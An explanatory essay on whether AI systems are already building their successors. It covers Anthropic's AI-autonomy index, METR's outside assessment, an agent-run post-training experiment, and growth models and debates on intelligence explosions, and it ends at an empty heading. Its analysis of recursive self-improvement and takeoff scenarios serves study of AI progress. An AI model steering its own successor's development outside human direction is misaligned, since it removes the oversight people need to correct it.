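In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development AI performs. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Claude had reached this level for 26 per cent of the measured work by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on about 90 per cent of the work. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* explains collaborating as doing "large chunks of work under close human direction". Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

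This closely resembles the supervised lab that does a quarter of its research with AI, except that the share is rising fast. But the quarter done with AI may not be the part that matters most to the next model. Anthropic also acknowledges that labs have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work has its own risks.

Anthropic's AL5 differs from Duan's Level 5 because Anthropic's scale measures how little human help the AI receives, while Duan's also measures what the AI improves. An AI that converted data files without any help would be at AL5 for that task but far below Duan's top level.

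OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern". The company uses this name for an AI that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still choose the tasks. OpenAI also released figures on its researchers' use of coding agents. One chart, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on the agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending doesn't measure what the agents discover. Turing Post, commenting on the disclosure, judged that choosing worthwhile problems and reliably checking results were still difficult.

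Outsiders got a closer look in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, 80 per cent of the increase is 40 per cent of the present pace, so this does not mean that AI does 80 per cent of the research.

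METR's findings on autonomy bear more directly on the checklist. The blogger thezvi quotes METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as having heard that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, with "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

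### An AI that ran its own training experiments

In *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Amazon carried out post-training to improve Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model from the chip company NVIDIA. People first wrote and checked a starting package containing the model, the data pipeline and the code for training and evaluation. They did not intervene again until the final submission several weeks later.

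In each of four rounds, eight identical agents each took a copy of the package. One left it unchanged, to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data. A ninth agent summarised the results, and a tenth rewrote the instructions for the next round. The model's score in NVIDIA's public reasoning contest rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The top human entry scored 0.87, and the system came eighth out of about 4,000.

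In the third round, the agents found changes that raised the system's internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93 but its contest score only from 0.84 to 0.85. The system then stopped trying to raise the internal score and looked for changes that might lower it but raise the contest score, which led to its best result. Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence.

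That interpretation is a little generous. People had already written fixed rules requiring the system to treat the contest leaderboard as authoritative and to use the gap between the two scores as a signal. The agents found out which apparent weakness was a distraction, but they had instructions to look for something like that. The system also consulted the leaderboard in every round, so its final score comes from a test it had used to guide its work. Human contestants could see the same leaderboard.

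The experiment covers most of one stage, post-training. It is also not very recursive, because every round restarted from the human-written package and the improved Nemotron never took over improving the next model. Shi and colleagues ran the full campaign once, with one base model and one benchmark, and say the result does not show that recursive self-improvement is close. They also ran the system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results to compare with.

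Other public tests have been smaller. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents workflows based on human experience, one chip, and ten hours to improve models of up to 4 billion parameters. The agents in *EvoTrainer* (2026) also revised the diagnostic tools that guided the training, which made the process more recursive. They beat a human-engineered baseline on a small model.

### Peter Bentley's objection

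Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that it was "nonsense" to think AIs would start generating better and better AIs by themselves. He said that programs have refined their own performance for decades, but that doing the research needed to build a more powerful successor is much harder. He also said that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

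The hardware condition is too strict for a single successor. Anthropic's engineers built Claude even though they mostly work with chips that other companies make. Likewise, an AI that made a better model on the same chips would have built a better successor. Hardware matters more for how long AIs could keep building better successors.

Bentley's point about research is harder to answer. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* argues that major improvements that require new ideas will remain human work for the foreseeable future. It compares self-improving AI with the attempt to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemistry. After seventy years, scientists have made many of the components but nothing that sustains itself.

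Anthropic replies that such ideas matter less often than people think. Breakthroughs like the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that work. If Anthropic is right, an AI could build a somewhat better successor without having an original idea. This seems the best reply to Bentley for one successor, but it is much less convincing for a long series, because the small improvements to any one design may run out.

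An experiment could help settle this. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper about robots, proposes that a system shows recursive gain when, under matched conditions, its revised method of improvement produces better later improvements than the old method. Anthropic's training-speed test partly meets this standard, since it gives successive Claude models the same task and the later ones do much better. But it doesn't measure how much of each model's advantage came from the work of earlier Claudes and how much came from people and computing power.

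### How the check goes wrong

The most common mistake is to treat writing a model's code as designing the model. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers have to check AI-written code line by line because too often it does not work. Anthropic rates the code's quality more highly but agrees that human review has become a bottleneck. Even perfect code would not show who designed the model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by the autumn staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures have different baselines, but the gap is still large. Perhaps the staff exaggerated, or much of their extra output does little to improve the next model.

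People also overlook who chose the goals. Yang, a sceptic quoted in Der Spiegel, says that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the smaller tasks alone. With today's models, people still decide which part of the code to improve. Even Yang's ideal system would start from a human goal, so a check should also ask how much that goal left for the AI to decide. Someone who asks for a better model leaves far more to the AI than someone who asks it to fix a particular bug.

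Finally, nearly all the evidence comes from companies with an interest in how it looks. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's June essay alongside a lot of sincere belief. Outside assessors can only partly solve this problem. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement.

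His reason is serious, but companies can also mislead without hiding anything important. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader would have inferred a lower number than the company's own estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

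### The checklist in late 2026

| Stage | Who does it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing research directions | People | Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, and OpenAI's "intern" works under human direction |
| Designing and running experiments | People and AI | Claude agents designed every experiment in one project, but people chose the problem and the scoring |
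| Writing code | Mostly AI, with people directing and reviewing | Claude writes over 80 per cent of Anthropic's merged code |
| Gathering data | Unclear at the leading labs | Agents changed the data pipeline in Amazon's experiment |
| Training | People, with a lot of help from AI | METR found no highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages |
| Evaluation | AI does some of the marking, and people set the standards | Claude judged the 129 research decisions under rules that Anthropic set |
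| Obtaining chips | People | Anthropic treats the supply of chips and power as a possible limit on what its AI can achieve |

No lab has shown that an AI has built a better AI by itself, and Anthropic says that this has not happened. If any substantial help from an AI counts as building its successor, it happened years ago. Sidley's description of people working only "at the edges" is roughly right for code, but not yet for the other stages.

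This answer would not change if Claude went from writing 80 per cent of the code to writing all of it. It would matter much more if an AI chose the research directions for a full-size model and the lab followed its choices (the first row). The strict definition would then nearly be met, even if people still read every line of the code.

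## Testing whether growth in intelligence speeds up

Suppose a lab let an AI choose the research directions for a full-size model, and the result was better than the AI that built it. Whether progress would then accelerate depends partly on whether the successor is better at AI research, since one that only translates more fluently is no help in building the next generation. The gain must also be large enough to offset the difficulty of finding further improvements once the easiest are gone. Progress speeds up only if the improvements get bigger or come sooner. If every successor takes a year to build and scores 10 points more than its builder, the series can continue indefinitely without speeding up.

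### What the returns exponent does

The growth equation dA/dt = kA^r reduces all this to one number, the returns exponent r. In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 0.7 per year.

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 5 years | 14 | 33 | 412 |
| 7 years | 30 | 134 | about 310 million |
| about 7.1 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

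When r is 1.2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.14t)^5, where t is the time in years. The bracket reaches zero after 1/0.14, or about 7.1, years, and A goes to infinity. When r is 0.8, the solution is A = (1 + 0.14t)^5. After the same 7.1 years, this bracket has grown to about 2, so A is about 2^5, or 32.

After one year the three columns differ by about 10 per cent, which is probably less than the error in any current measure of AI capability. By year 5 they are easy to tell apart. Progress can still be large when r is below 1. A 32-fold gain in seven years could change AI beyond recognition, even though each doubling takes longer than the one before.

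### Where the exponent comes from

To use the equation, someone has to work out what r is for AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers repeating work or waiting for colleagues. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, then every time A doubles, the growth rate a team of fixed size can achieve falls by about 24 per cent.

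When people do the research, better technology does not automatically supply more researchers. A fixed team has an r of 1 − β, or 0.6 in this example, and percentage growth slows unless the lab keeps hiring. When AI does the research, better software also means more researchers. Let A be the software's efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given chip can do, and let C be a fixed stock of chips. The amount of AI labour is then C times A. Putting CA in place of L gives

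dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C are constant, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. In the example, each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which raises the growth rate by 41 per cent. It also uses up easy ideas, which lowers the rate by 24 per cent. Together, these effects make the growth rate about 7 per cent higher, and r is 1.1. If β were 0.6 instead, r would be 0.9, and the growth rate would keep falling even as the number of AI researchers rose.

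### The estimates so far

Nobody has observed many generations of AI systems doing research, so economists estimate these parameters from years when people did the research. They usually report the ratio λ/β, which they also call r. The ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. It passes 1 at the same point as the exponent in the growth equation, but the two are different quantities. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, for example, the ratio is 1.25 and the exponent is 1.1.

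One of the best-known tests is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They collected estimates of how long it took to halve the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance. The estimates ranged from 25 days, for a program that played the video game Dota, to 16 months for image recognition. For language models they settled on about six months. The number of researchers, which they used to measure research effort, had probably taken longer than that to double. They therefore concluded that if AI fully automated its own research, its progress could probably keep accelerating on the chips it already had.

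Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They expected full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–24, with a median of 8, and gave about a 60 per cent chance that progress would then accelerate further. The initial jump and the later acceleration are separate predictions, because a lab could become eight times faster and then gradually slow down.

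A range from 0.4 to 3.6 allows for anything from growth that quickly fizzles out to an extreme explosion, and some of the other inputs are nearly as uncertain. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five lab employees to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would hide this.

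In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill did the calculation in two ways for the research group Epoch AI. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates of the ratio were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work on vision.

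Their other method used OpenAI's growth after the launch of ChatGPT. Each year, spending on computing rose about 3.7-fold, staff numbers rose about 2.3-fold, and training efficiency across the field improved about threefold. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, as its share of research spending suggests, these figures imply a ratio of about 0.96. The result is sensitive to the efficiency figure: *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated gains of about sixfold a year, which would raise the ratio to about 1.6.

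Either way, Ho and Whitfill then make their most important adjustment, which accounts for computing power. AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. If the supply of chips stays fixed, a growing AI workforce increases only one of the two inputs, and on the weights above it affects progress only a third as much as the simple model assumes. Dividing by three brings all of their estimates below 1, as well as the 1.6. If researchers cannot substitute for computing at all, an explosion is even less likely, because the supply of experiments then limits progress however large λ/β is.

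The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. Eth and Davidson think there are workarounds, because better algorithms have also reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. That would be much more informative than another estimate based on paper counts, although running the experiment at the scale of a frontier model would cost as much as building one.

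*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback from other research sectors and from the money that a growing economy can spend on research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a finite-time singularity within six years. A weak feedback loop in one sector can matter less if loops in other sectors reinforce it. The simulation is calibrated to trends in AI progress, so uncertainty about those trends also applies to its results.

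Jones's model also puts no limit on how much research people or machines can do at once, so with enough researchers progress becomes almost instantaneous. This could make all these estimates too high for a very large AI workforce. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try one change before knowing what to try next.

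On his account, the outcome depends on how quickly methods for dividing and combining research improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual model holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate once, after which it stays constant.

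AI researchers may well be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr.

### How long it takes to go round the loop

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, so every tiny improvement immediately speeds up work on the next. In practice, a lab has to finish building a model before the model can help with its successor. Ord argues that the generation time, which is the time needed to get from one model to its successor, largely determines whether growth can reach infinity.

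Suppose each generation takes exactly a year and adds A² to the capability A. The continuous version of this, with r = 2, has a finite-time singularity. In yearly steps, an A of 2 becomes 6, then 42, then 1,806, then more than 3 million. A is still finite in every year, because it has grown by a finite amount in each of a finite number of steps. Making each improvement larger wouldn't change this. To reach infinity by a definite date, the process would have to complete infinitely many steps before that date.

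That is possible only if generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Halving the time at each step is fast enough. Steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are not, because their total grows without limit. Ord's theorem also requires the improvements to add up to infinity.

A process that easily meets one condition still has no singularity if it fails the other. Ord compares a process whose nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A with one whose nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The first improves far faster but never has a singularity, while the second has one after about 100 years.

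Rising growth rates are therefore weaker evidence of an approaching vertical asymptote than many people would think. Suppose capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions. Suppose AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years. Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because somebody has to make and install the new chips.

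| Year | Speed with no floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

The two versions are identical until year 3.75. After that, the version with a floor doubles every three months, which is exponential growth by a factor of 16 each year. Before then, an observer could not tell the versions apart from the speed of the computers and would have to know about the chip factory.

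Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that a loop of improvement takes. Developing a new method of making chips can take decades and improving pre-training takes months, but an AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software around the model that supplies tools and instructions) in seconds. The loops that take seconds are short because they change so little, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

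Ord describes a plausible explosion in four phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off near some limit. The second phase is an intelligence explosion even though the "infinite progress" version of the singularity never happens. He also warns that slower kinds of growth are not necessarily safe. If AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

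### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

David Chalmers carefully set out the argument for a long series of successors in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He begins with AI as intelligent as people. If people built it by a method that allows further improvement, they or the AI should be able to build AI+, which is more intelligent than any human. He then follows Good in arguing that AI+ can design something better still, and that its successor can do the same. Repeating this step leads to AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

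The repeated step relies on the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability. If every AI is 10 per cent more capable than its builder, capability grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. That takes less than a year and a half if each generation takes a week, and 73 years if each takes a year. So even if the thesis is true, showing that AI++ will arrive quickly also requires a claim about generation time.

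Chalmers supports the thesis partly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right. The estimates of λ and β are better evidence for the thesis, though they also come from a short stretch of history.

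One of Thorstad's five general arguments against the singularity hypothesis is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Research on computer chips became about 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He argues that using AIs to do the research would not solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

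Jones's equation already includes this effect, as β. Chips kept improving at the same pace throughout that eighteenfold decline because companies kept spending more money and hiring more people. The disputed point is whether AI can increase its own research effort just as fast. Drug research doesn't settle this, because a new drug can't do the research that leads to the next one. But Thorstad is right that even a small shortfall becomes large when it compounds over many generations.

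He also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the rest stay as slow as before, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. This is correct if the slow tenth stays fixed, but Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply, in effect, that automation may shrink it. If it shrinks to a hundredth, the algorithm can run a hundred times faster. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth when automation advances quickly enough. It is still unknown whether automation will advance that quickly in the slowest parts of AI research.

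Physical limits are another of his objections. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. An explosion in software could get around these limits for a while by using existing chips more efficiently, but how long depends on how much waste there is to remove. Davidson and Houlden guess that efficiency could improve by between 6 and 16 powers of ten before reaching its limits. The ends of that range differ by a factor of ten billion, so the guess is very imprecise.

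Thorstad adds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, referring to the claim that intelligence will grow exponentially or faster until machines surpass people by orders of magnitude. He seems right that those who make this claim have to provide the evidence. But Ord observes that a model of super-exponential growth can be useful even if it fits for only a few years, as exponential models are for populations that later run out of room. Someone who expects only a few years of acceleration therefore needs much less evidence.

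### Why the scale matters

The remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, where computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts anyone wants to say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

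Ord has an answer to the chess example, though he does not mention Thorstad. On the usual Elo scale for rating chess players, a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating an opponent who never improves multiply by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are accurate, and it's unclear that either is more natural.

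This weakens Thorstad's evidence but doesn't meet his challenge to his opponents. He asks them for a measure that grows exponentially and also tracks the ability to design better AI. The odds of winning at chess grow exponentially but don't track that ability.

Changing the scale can turn acceleration into steady growth, or steady growth into a slowdown, but it cannot so easily remove a finite-time singularity. If a quantity goes to infinity at a certain date, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date. The test for infinity therefore depends less on the choice of scale than the test for acceleration does, but only among measures that grow without bound together.

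METR's time horizon, perhaps the most widely quoted measure of AI progress, may not show whether growth in intelligence is speeding up. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. Suppose an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in any hour of work. With a time horizon of 10 hours, it would complete about 93 per cent of one-hour tasks. With a horizon of 100 hours, it would complete 99.3 per cent, and with an infinite horizon, all of them. The time horizon could therefore grow to infinity just because the AI stopped making mistakes on this kind of task, even if it still learned slowly, lacked originality or failed at harder problems.

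Efficiency has a different drawback, which is that its growth adds researchers without improving their quality. In the derivation of r, A measures how much AI labour a chip can provide, so Ord calls the result of growth in A a "labour explosion". Ho and Whitfill suggest that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model that could barely write a coherent page, would have little impact on the world. But a lab could also use efficient AI to find ways of making AI smarter, so Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound.

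OpenAI has proposed measuring progress by the perplexity of its base models (models after pre-training only), according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing between ten equally likely options. Companies can measure it consistently over many years, but it has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly. Improvement in perplexity must therefore slow eventually, whatever happens to a model's other abilities.

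### What the measures show

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. It later added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. On the revised data, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at ten times a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

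That prediction is now hard to check with the same test. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, which Anthropic notes was near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. *My picture of the present in AI* describes the older version of the test as mostly saturated for success rates of 50 per cent. When a model can do nearly all the tasks, its score depends on a few long ones, and the error becomes large.

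Combined indices try to avoid this by joining many tests. The scores of models that took the same two tests show how much harder one test is than the other. Ho and colleagues use these overlaps to place every model and test on a single scale, so they can compare an old model with a new one that never took the same test. Epoch AI calculates that the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year on this scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. However, the units have no meaning outside the statistical model, and nobody knows whether a gain of 0.6 units at the top of the scale adds as much research ability as the same gain lower down.

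Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to late 2025, reports that the best score on Epoch's index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. METR's time horizons grew about 40 per cent faster from October 2024. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then tested how well several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, predicted data they had not been fitted to on four measures of capability. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

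That explanation matters because a new training method can speed up progress without starting a loop. If reasoning models doubled the pace of progress and it then held steady, a graph would show a straight line that bends once and continues straight, whereas in an intelligence explosion the line would keep getting steeper.

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that growth sped up again. Anthropic's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. METR estimates overall that the pace doubled, but this is very uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change.

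This evidence depends a good deal on unreleased models. thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. According to Infobae, METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, a return to the normal pace would look like acceleration.

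Better algorithms probably contribute more to capability than extra computing and data do. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that they account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress. If that is right, progress comes mostly from work that AI researchers could do without new chips, which supports the case for a software explosion. But the same post says that better algorithms depend partly on computing for experiments, which supports Ho and Whitfill's adjustment. A lab may use relatively little computing to train its final model after using much more on the experiments that showed how to train it, so METR's finding about training computing doesn't rule out a contribution from those experiments.

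### What a few years of data can settle

A few years of data can show that a particular measure rose faster in one period than in another, and for combined indices the evidence of this is now fairly strong. But a speed-up at Anthropic is not enough to determine r. The growth equation derived above assumes that AI does all the research, whereas in 2026 AI was still taking over from people. As AI's share of the work rises, research gets faster even if r is below 1. That source of acceleration ends once AI does all the research, and if r is below 1, growth then starts to slow.

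A total can also grow at an increasing rate when each of its parts grows at a steady one. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing steadily at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's at about 10 times. Growth in the total sped up because Anthropic came to make up a larger share of it. An index of the best AI models could similarly accelerate if a lab improving at a faster but steady rate overtook the others.

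No amount of data from a limited period can show that capability is heading for infinity. Ord proves that the outcome depends on how growth behaves at every later level of capability, so growth could still explode after a slow period or level off after a fast one. He still counts an r above 1, measured over some range, as modest evidence for an explosion. Continued acceleration after AI's share of the research had stopped rising would be stronger evidence, because a rising share could no longer explain it.

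Ord also suggests requiring labs to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning. The interval between finished models equals the generation time only if each model did much of the work on the next. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, about six weeks apart on average. With runs that finished so close together, work on one model probably began before the previous one was ready to help, so six weeks is probably not the generation time.

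## Measuring the growth of information

Information is easier to measure than intelligence because it has a standard unit, the bit. But people use "information growth" to mean growth in storage, transmission, computation or knowledge. A weather station can store a year of temperature readings and send them to a forecasting centre, where a computer calculates tomorrow's weather. This increases storage, transmission and computation, but it can happen without anyone learning anything new about how weather works. Knowledge grows only when someone learns something new, for example when a meteorologist works out from the readings why some storms turn into hurricanes.

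Writers on the singularity have used all four measures. Tipler's theory of a collapsing universe ends in a state of infinite information, which is roughly a claim about storage. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen emphasises transmission. In Sandberg's summary of his argument, solutions found in one place spread to others, so better media speed up innovation, including the invention of better media. Solomonoff's model depends on how much computing a dollar can buy. Kurzweil's model is about knowledge, although it also depends on an assumption about computing.

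### Kurzweil's model of world knowledge

Kurzweil starts with the world's knowledge, W, and the speed of technology, V. Technology advances in proportion to knowledge, so V = c₁W, and knowledge grows in proportion to the speed of technology, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth.

He then adds N, the resources available for computing, and assumes that N grows exponentially. Knowledge now grows in proportion to both V and N:

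dW/dt = cN(t)W

Here c combines the constants. The percentage growth rate of knowledge keeps rising because N does, and W grows double exponentially but never reaches infinity.

Sandberg's criticism that N rises regardless of W matters because a little feedback from W to N would change the outcome. If N grew in proportion to W, the equation would become dW/dt = cW², which has a finite-time singularity. If N grew only as the square root of W, the returns exponent would still be 1.5, which is also high enough to produce a finite-time singularity.

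In this example, knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows by 5 per cent a year.

| Year | Knowledge if computing doubles every ten years | Knowledge if computing grows in proportion to it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 19 | 7.2 | 20 |
| 20 | 8.7 | infinite |

After 15 years, the world's knowledge differs by only about 7 per cent between the two versions, so even a perfect record of it would barely distinguish them. A record of computing would distinguish them better, because computing would have grown 2.8-fold in Kurzweil's version and fourfold in the other, and its doubling time would have shrunk only in the latter.

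Kurzweil expected weak feedback. He argued that when the number of internet users doubles, the internet serves twice as many people but becomes only slightly more useful to each of them. He therefore put the value of a network of n users at n log n, rather than the n² of the better-known Metcalfe's law.

### What Hilbert and López counted

In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) estimated how much information the world's devices could handle between 1986 and 2007. They covered 60 technologies, from newspapers and vinyl records to hard disks and mobile phones. For each one, they multiplied the number of devices by the performance of a typical device, drawing on 1,120 sources.

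They also adjusted for compression, which makes files smaller, by measuring all information as if it had been compressed with the best methods of 2007. Because compression improved, a hard disk of a given size could hold about sixty times as much video in 2007 as in 1986. Without the adjustment, its capacity would seem the same in both years.

| Capacity per person | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
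|---|---|---|---|
| Application-specific computing | 14 months | 81% | about 380 times |
| General-purpose computing | 18 months | 59% | about 100 times |
| Telecommunication | 34 months | 28% | about 12 times |
| Storage | 40 months | 23% | 8 times |
| Broadcasting | 12.3 years | 6% | about 1.8 times |

The last two columns are calculated from the rounded doubling times, so they differ slightly from the paper's yearly rates for computing, which are 83 per cent for application-specific computers and 58 per cent for general-purpose ones. Application-specific computers are chips built for a fixed task, such as those in cars, household appliances and graphics cards. General-purpose computers include PCs, phones and games consoles.

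The rows measure different things. Storage is the space available, full or empty, while the two kinds of communication are what people sent or received. Computing is what every machine could do if it ran all the time. When Hilbert and López counted only the time people spent using their general-purpose computers, the total fell to between 6 and 9 per cent of that capacity.

A total can vary greatly depending on whether it measures capacity or actual use. In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2012) calculate that the world's internet connections would have carried 13.6 zettabytes in 2007 if they had all run at full speed all day. (A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes, or 1,000 exabytes.) Actual traffic was about 200 times smaller.

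### Which measures sped up

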